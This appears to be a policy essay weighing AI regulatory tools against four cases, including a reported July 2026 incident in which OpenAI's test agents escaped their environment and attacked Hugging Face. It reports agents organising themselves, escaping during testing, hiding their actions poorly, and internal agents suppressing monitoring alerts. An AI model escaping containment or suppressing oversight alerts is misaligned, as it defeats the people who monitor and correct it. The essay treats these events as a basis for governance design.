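Once a law exists, legislators can amend it to deal with a new threat instead of starting again. *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Tokson, Arbel and Lin, 2024) adds that the same procedure can address both current harms and frontier risks. Its example is red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A regulator might require red-teaming to prevent toxic answers, but the testers would also learn how easily people can manipulate the model and how much dangerous information it contains.

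The EU's experience partly supports them, since legislators added rules for general-purpose models to a draft law about uses of AI. But amendments can also delay rules, and in 2026 the EU used one to postpone its rules on hiring. In Colorado, the first law gave opponents something specific to oppose, and the state replaced it before it took effect.

Red-teaming would help with a chatbot that ranks CVs, but it would have done little for the sepsis alarm, which failed on ordinary patients without anyone trying to make it fail.

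Arbel and colleagues also expect lawsuits over present harms to give early warning of dangerous systems. *Mobley v. Workday* has been slow to do so because the plaintiffs still don't have Workday's bias tests.

### Does each concern add political support?

Arbel and colleagues compare AI with climate change, where people who notice extreme weather now are more likely to worry about the distant future. In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, headlines about extinction did not make people care less about immediate harms, which is consistent with this comparison.

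But a bill that combines two causes doesn't always win the votes of everyone who supports either one. Suppose that in a legislature of 100 members, 45 want rules on hiring software, 40 want rules on frontier models, and 25 of these want both. If all 60 members who want at least one set of rules would accept the other to get it, a combined bill passes with 60 votes. If members reject any bill containing rules they don't want, it gets only 25.

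Advocates and lawmakers have sometimes addressed current harms and frontier risks together and sometimes separately. Trade unions, churches and the publisher of the pause letter agreed on 33 principles in March 2026, but signing a declaration costs a business nothing. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants strong frontier rules, opposed the Great American AI Act draft because of its effect on state laws. California, New York and Illinois passed their frontier laws without attaching rules on hiring.

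### The argument from uncertainty

Arbel and colleagues argue for precaution against a catastrophe because nobody can assign it a reliable probability, although they don't think it is likely. When reliable probabilities are unavailable, they favour maximin, a rule for choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad.

Suppose that releasing models freely is worth 100 to society if all goes well and −1,000 if it goes badly, while licensing is worth 60 and −100. Maximin favours licensing, however unlikely the bad outcome is. Someone who compares averages would prefer free release if the chance of the bad outcome were below about 4%. The choice of rule therefore matters most when the danger is real but small, as Arbel and colleagues believe it is with AI.

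Maximin makes sense only where the probabilities are unknown. Researchers can count missed cases of sepsis, and an employer can count the people its software selects, so regulators can weigh costs and benefits for these uses in the usual way. A single licensing office would need both methods and would have to decide which applied to each product.

### Special rules for frontier developers

Anderljung and colleagues give three reasons for regulating frontier models separately. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed. Developers can't reliably prevent misuse once many people have access to a model. And models can spread quickly, which lets people get around the safeguards.

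The proposals are safety standards, registration and reporting so that officials know what companies are building, and a regulator that can punish violations or issue licences. Developers of the most capable models might have to assess the risks before training and avoid large jumps in ability from one model to the next.

The break-in supports the argument about surprise, because OpenAI had not expected hundreds of agents to organise themselves. It also shows that an assessment just before release can come too late. The sepsis alarm and Uber's pricing raise different problems, because neither had a general ability that its maker might discover only after training.

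Another proposal is to regulate the company rather than each model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) suggests triggers such as a developer's spending on AI research. Such rules could cover how a company isolates its tests and who has authority to stop them. OpenAI's failures in July were largely in these areas and involved both a commercial model and an unreleased prototype. California partly takes this approach by putting its heaviest duties on developers with high revenue.

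Enforcement is also easier when there are only a few companies to watch, as the Institute for Law & AI points out. But a small company that copied or cheaply improved a dangerous model might fall below a spending threshold, and a rule for frontier companies wouldn't apply to the employers and hospitals that use ordinary software.

### Kolt on rare, large harms

Kolt, a legal scholar, argued in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024) that laws written for immediate harms tend to miss rare and very large ones. In his account, people, including lawmakers, overlook unlikely disasters, and conventional risk analysis encourages them to disregard whatever they can't quantify. He adds that AI companies do not bear the full cost of harm to society, so competition gives them little reason to prevent the harms that these laws miss.

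He found that the American and European proposals of the time dealt poorly with general-purpose systems, the spread and misuse of models, and damage to social and political institutions. The final EU Act and the American state laws have since addressed parts of the first two. Damage to institutions is harder to regulate, and California's definition of a catastrophe leaves most of it out.

Kolt recommends that governments try to anticipate large harms, use a varied set of measures that can expand quickly, keep experimenting, and give more weight to the worst outcomes. The measures should also be unlikely to fail together. Three independent checks that each miss one dangerous incident in five would together miss one in 125. But if all three begin with a report from the company, and the company fails to notice one incident in five, together they miss at least one in five.

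The laws that might have applied in July have this weakness, because their reporting deadlines depend on the developer noticing the incident. Having several laws is therefore not enough to give the variety Kolt wants. At least one would have to rely on someone else, such as the victim or an outside monitor, to notice incidents.

### What sector regulators know

At a congressional hearing, an IBM representative said Congress should regulate only applications of AI, such as credit decisions and screening job applicants. Arbel and colleagues call this view "myopic". It also suits IBM, which sells AI to other businesses, because much of the burden of regulation would fall on its customers.

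There is a good argument for sector regulation, because sector regulators know the context in which people use a system, and a general AI office would have to learn it. A health regulator can ask whether an alert came before the doctor had acted. An employment agency can judge whether a requirement is necessary for a job.

However, a regulator's knowledge is of little use without the authority to act. The FDA understands medical software, but Epic's first alarm did not need FDA review. The regulator closest to the workplace also does not always act first. The largest penalty for Uber's deactivations came from the Dutch data protection authority, whose remit covers every industry.

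The break-in does not fall within any sector. Hugging Face could call the police, but no agency was already inspecting OpenAI's tests the way a medical regulator inspects a device maker.

### Resilience instead of limits on models

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should put less effort into controlling models and more into helping society cope with them. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its largest effects to take decades. They recommend resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, as the main protection against catastrophe.

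The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* developed the argument before the break-in. It argues that an intervention is more extraordinary, and needs a stronger justification, if it acts on harm that has not yet happened, restricts people who would not cause the harm themselves, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The use of export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 had at least the last two features.

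Kapoor and Narayanan's main objection to limits is that they are brittle. Controls on nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent material, and rivals can match the leading models within months. A government that relied on stopping dangerous models from spreading would have to keep tightening its controls, and a single cheaper training method could make them all ineffective.

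Their preferred model is the history of cybersecurity. Automated tools can find software flaws far faster than people can. These tools have been freely available for years, and defenders have used them to repair their own systems. To guard against biological weapons, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA and track access to dangerous materials, which would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

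Hugging Face's response in July supports part of this. It detected the agents and shut them out without OpenAI's help. Limits on models also hindered its defense. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that Hugging Face could not defend itself with frontier models from OpenAI or Anthropic because the Trump administration had made the companies restrict their models' cyber abilities, so it turned to Chinese models.

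But Hugging Face is a technology company with skilled staff, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended. They blame slow policymaking for the lack of investment, but slow policymaking is also a reason to doubt that resilience will arrive in time. In the UK AI Security Institute's December tests, two OpenAI models took over a simulated network that nobody was defending, which is worrying for organisations with no security team.

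In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, their reply to the summer's events, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how fast hacking ability could improve. They still see the incidents mainly as security failures and argue that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the break-in. They add that stronger agents will need better methods and that companies should be liable for what their agents do.

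They are also reassured that the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. OpenAI weakened this argument three weeks later, when it reported that internal agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts.

Kapoor and Narayanan now want standards for how AI companies are organised, which brings them close to supporters of entity-based rules. The two sides still disagree, mostly about whether governments should restrict the release of models.

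Resilience helps less in the other cases. Doctors already provided some in the sepsis case, where they had usually ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. Job applicants would be safer if employers used different tools, so that one tool's mistake did not affect all their applications. Drivers can't escape low pay by adapting when they have few other places to work.

### Five tools on four cases

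Officials have to choose regulatory tools whether they write one law or several. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examines disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and warns that a tool may not address the harm that prompted it, or may serve one goal at the expense of another.

Both problems arise here. Registering Uber's pay system would do nothing about drivers' waiting time. A bias audit needs data on race or health that privacy law is meant to keep from employers. Limits on AI models' hacking ability can hinder defenders as well as attackers.

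| Tool | Sepsis alarm | Automated hiring | Platform pay | July 2026 break-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Strong, if done on local patients | Useful, once somebody chooses a measure of fairness | Weak, as the software may work as intended | Necessary, but the test itself caused the harm |
| Incident reporting | Useful only if hospitals look for missed cases | Weak for single rejections | Weak, as there is often no single event | Strong, if the developer notices |
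| Outside audits | Strong | Strong, with access to applicant data | Can check pay figures but not raise them | Useful for finding weak controls |
| Liability | Difficult, as each patient must show what caused the harm | Possible, but slow | Only if the platform breaks a law | Possible for July, inadequate for a catastrophe |
| Explanation and human review | Little use | Good for factual errors, poor for group bias | Good for dismissal, poor for low pay | No use |

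Each tool also depends on information that somebody has to collect and be willing to share.

| Tool | What somebody must measure | Who holds the information | Where it fails most clearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Accuracy, selection rates, dangerous abilities | Developers, and hospitals or employers for local data | Harm that comes from a system's purpose |
| Incident reporting | Failures, near misses and how often people use the system | Whoever notices first | Harm visible only in averages |
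| Outside audits | Whether records and controls match the company's claims | The audited company | Fast events between two audits |
| Liability | Loss, cause and fault | Mostly the defendant | Harm too small to sue over or too large to pay for |
| Explanation and human review | The factors behind one decision | The deployer, and often its supplier | Victims about whom nobody made a decision |

A hospital can test the sepsis alarm by counting how many sepsis patients it flags. Estimating a sensitivity of about 33% to within five percentage points takes roughly 340 patients with sepsis, or about 5,200 hospital stays at Michigan's sepsis rate of 6.6%.

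Rare behaviour in agents is much harder to rule out. If a developer runs 10,000 tests and sees no escape, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, 50,000 further runs would produce about 15 escapes. This calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but in July the agents were influencing one another.

Audits suit problems that last. An auditor with applicant records could find a gap in selection rates months after it appeared. In July, OpenAI resumed testing two days after shutting down a compromised server, so a yearly or six-monthly audit would probably have come too late. But an auditor could have asked beforehand who was allowed to stop a test.

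Liability can be hard to prove in hospitals. Suppose that an earlier alert would cut the risk of death from 20% to 15%. Of 1,000 patients whom the alarm missed, 200 would die, and an earlier alert would have saved 50 of them. The chance that it would have prevented any one death is therefore only 25%, so a court that asks whether the fault "more likely than not" caused the death would reject all 200 claims.

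*Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) proposes a new corporate offence to cover agents. Tougher penalties may do little if nobody detects the harm. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the certainty of punishment deters people far more than its severity. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three intrusions it had missed. A law that punished only the incidents a company discovered would give it a reason not to look for them, so liability would also have to cover a failure to monitor.

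Rights to explanation and review apply only when there is a decision that someone can question. When the sepsis alarm does not go off, the patient has no alert to ask about. No decision was made about anyone at Hugging Face either, and a human review would have had to happen inside OpenAI while the tests were running.

### What a single incident database would record

Incident reporting looks like the easiest tool to share, because every case involves a system, a date and somebody who suffered a loss. The table gives possible entries for one database covering all four cases.

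| Field | Missed sepsis | Biased ranking | Pay cut | Break-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers an entry | A review finds more missed cases than the maker stated | Selection rates differ by more than a set margin | Hourly pay falls by more than a set margin | An agent leaves its permitted environment |
| Who could file it | Hospital | Vendor or employer | Platform, or drivers who pool their data | Developer or victim |
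| Example | About 1,700 missed out of 2,500 | 120 of 400 men and 66 of 300 women selected | £19.06 an hour, down from £22.20 | About 700 agents attacking, 41 server units affected |
| Evidence of harm | Whether treatment came late | Whether rejected applicants were qualified, which is often unknown | Weekly earnings after costs | What the agents copied or changed |
| What to keep confidential | Patient records | Applicants' race, age and health | Drivers' movements | Flaws that nobody has repaired |

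The sepsis figures are approximate totals for the Michigan study. If the hospital filed one report per missed patient, it would create about 1,700 entries, while the break-in could be a single entry. Counting entries would then make sepsis alarms look about 1,700 times as dangerous as escaped agents. If OpenAI instead filed one report for each of the 17,600 hostile actions, the agents would look more dangerous. The database therefore needs one entry per fault, listing how many people or systems were affected and how many were exposed.

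A missed case also does not always harm the patient. If a doctor had already started treatment, the lack of an alert may have made no difference. To count the patients affected by the fault, the hospital would have to compare the time of each missed alert with the times of the doctor's orders, as Kamran and colleagues did.

An entry for a biased ranking has to describe a group. The gap between men and women in the table's invented example would justify an investigation, because if the software selected both at the same rate, chance would produce a gap at least that large among that many applicants only about 2% of the time.

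Whether a fall in pay counts as an incident depends on how pay is measured. Suppose platforms had to report any fall of more than 10% in a year. The 14% fall in UK drivers' pay per hour logged in would trigger a report, but the 3% fall in pay per active hour, the measure Uber uses, would not. If the law left the definition to platforms, they would probably report no incidents.

Either OpenAI or Hugging Face could have written the entry for the break-in, but neither knew the full story. Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and that OpenAI got in touch that day to ask about it. On 20 July, OpenAI asked for help cancelling Hugging Face credentials that it had found in its own investigation. OpenAI realised that both companies were looking at the same attack only after Hugging Face replied that it had already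 cancelled them.

If OpenAI had already reported its agents' escapes in May and June as near misses, officials reading Hugging Face's entry on 16 July might have contacted OpenAI at once. But the rules would have to cover near misses, and most reporting laws don't. Hugging Face's entry would also have had little detail, since its chief executive was still publicly asking OpenAI for the agents' records later that month (Ticong, 2026, *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute*).

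Public access raises another conflict of the kind Guha and colleagues describe. Other developers need to know how the agents escaped, but publishing a flaw before it is repaired helps attackers. Officials could release a short description immediately and the technical details once the flaw is repaired. To discourage companies from withholding information, a regulator might reduce penalties for those that report promptly and completely, while leaving victims free to sue.

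One database would be most useful where products share a model. If a hospital's note-taking assistant and an employer's CV-ranking tool both began to fail after a change to the model they share, a health regulator and a labour agency would each see one unexplained fault. If each entry in the database listed the model and its version, somebody could connect the two. Epic's formula and Uber's pricing software share no known component, so separate records at a health regulator and a labour agency would work about as well for them.
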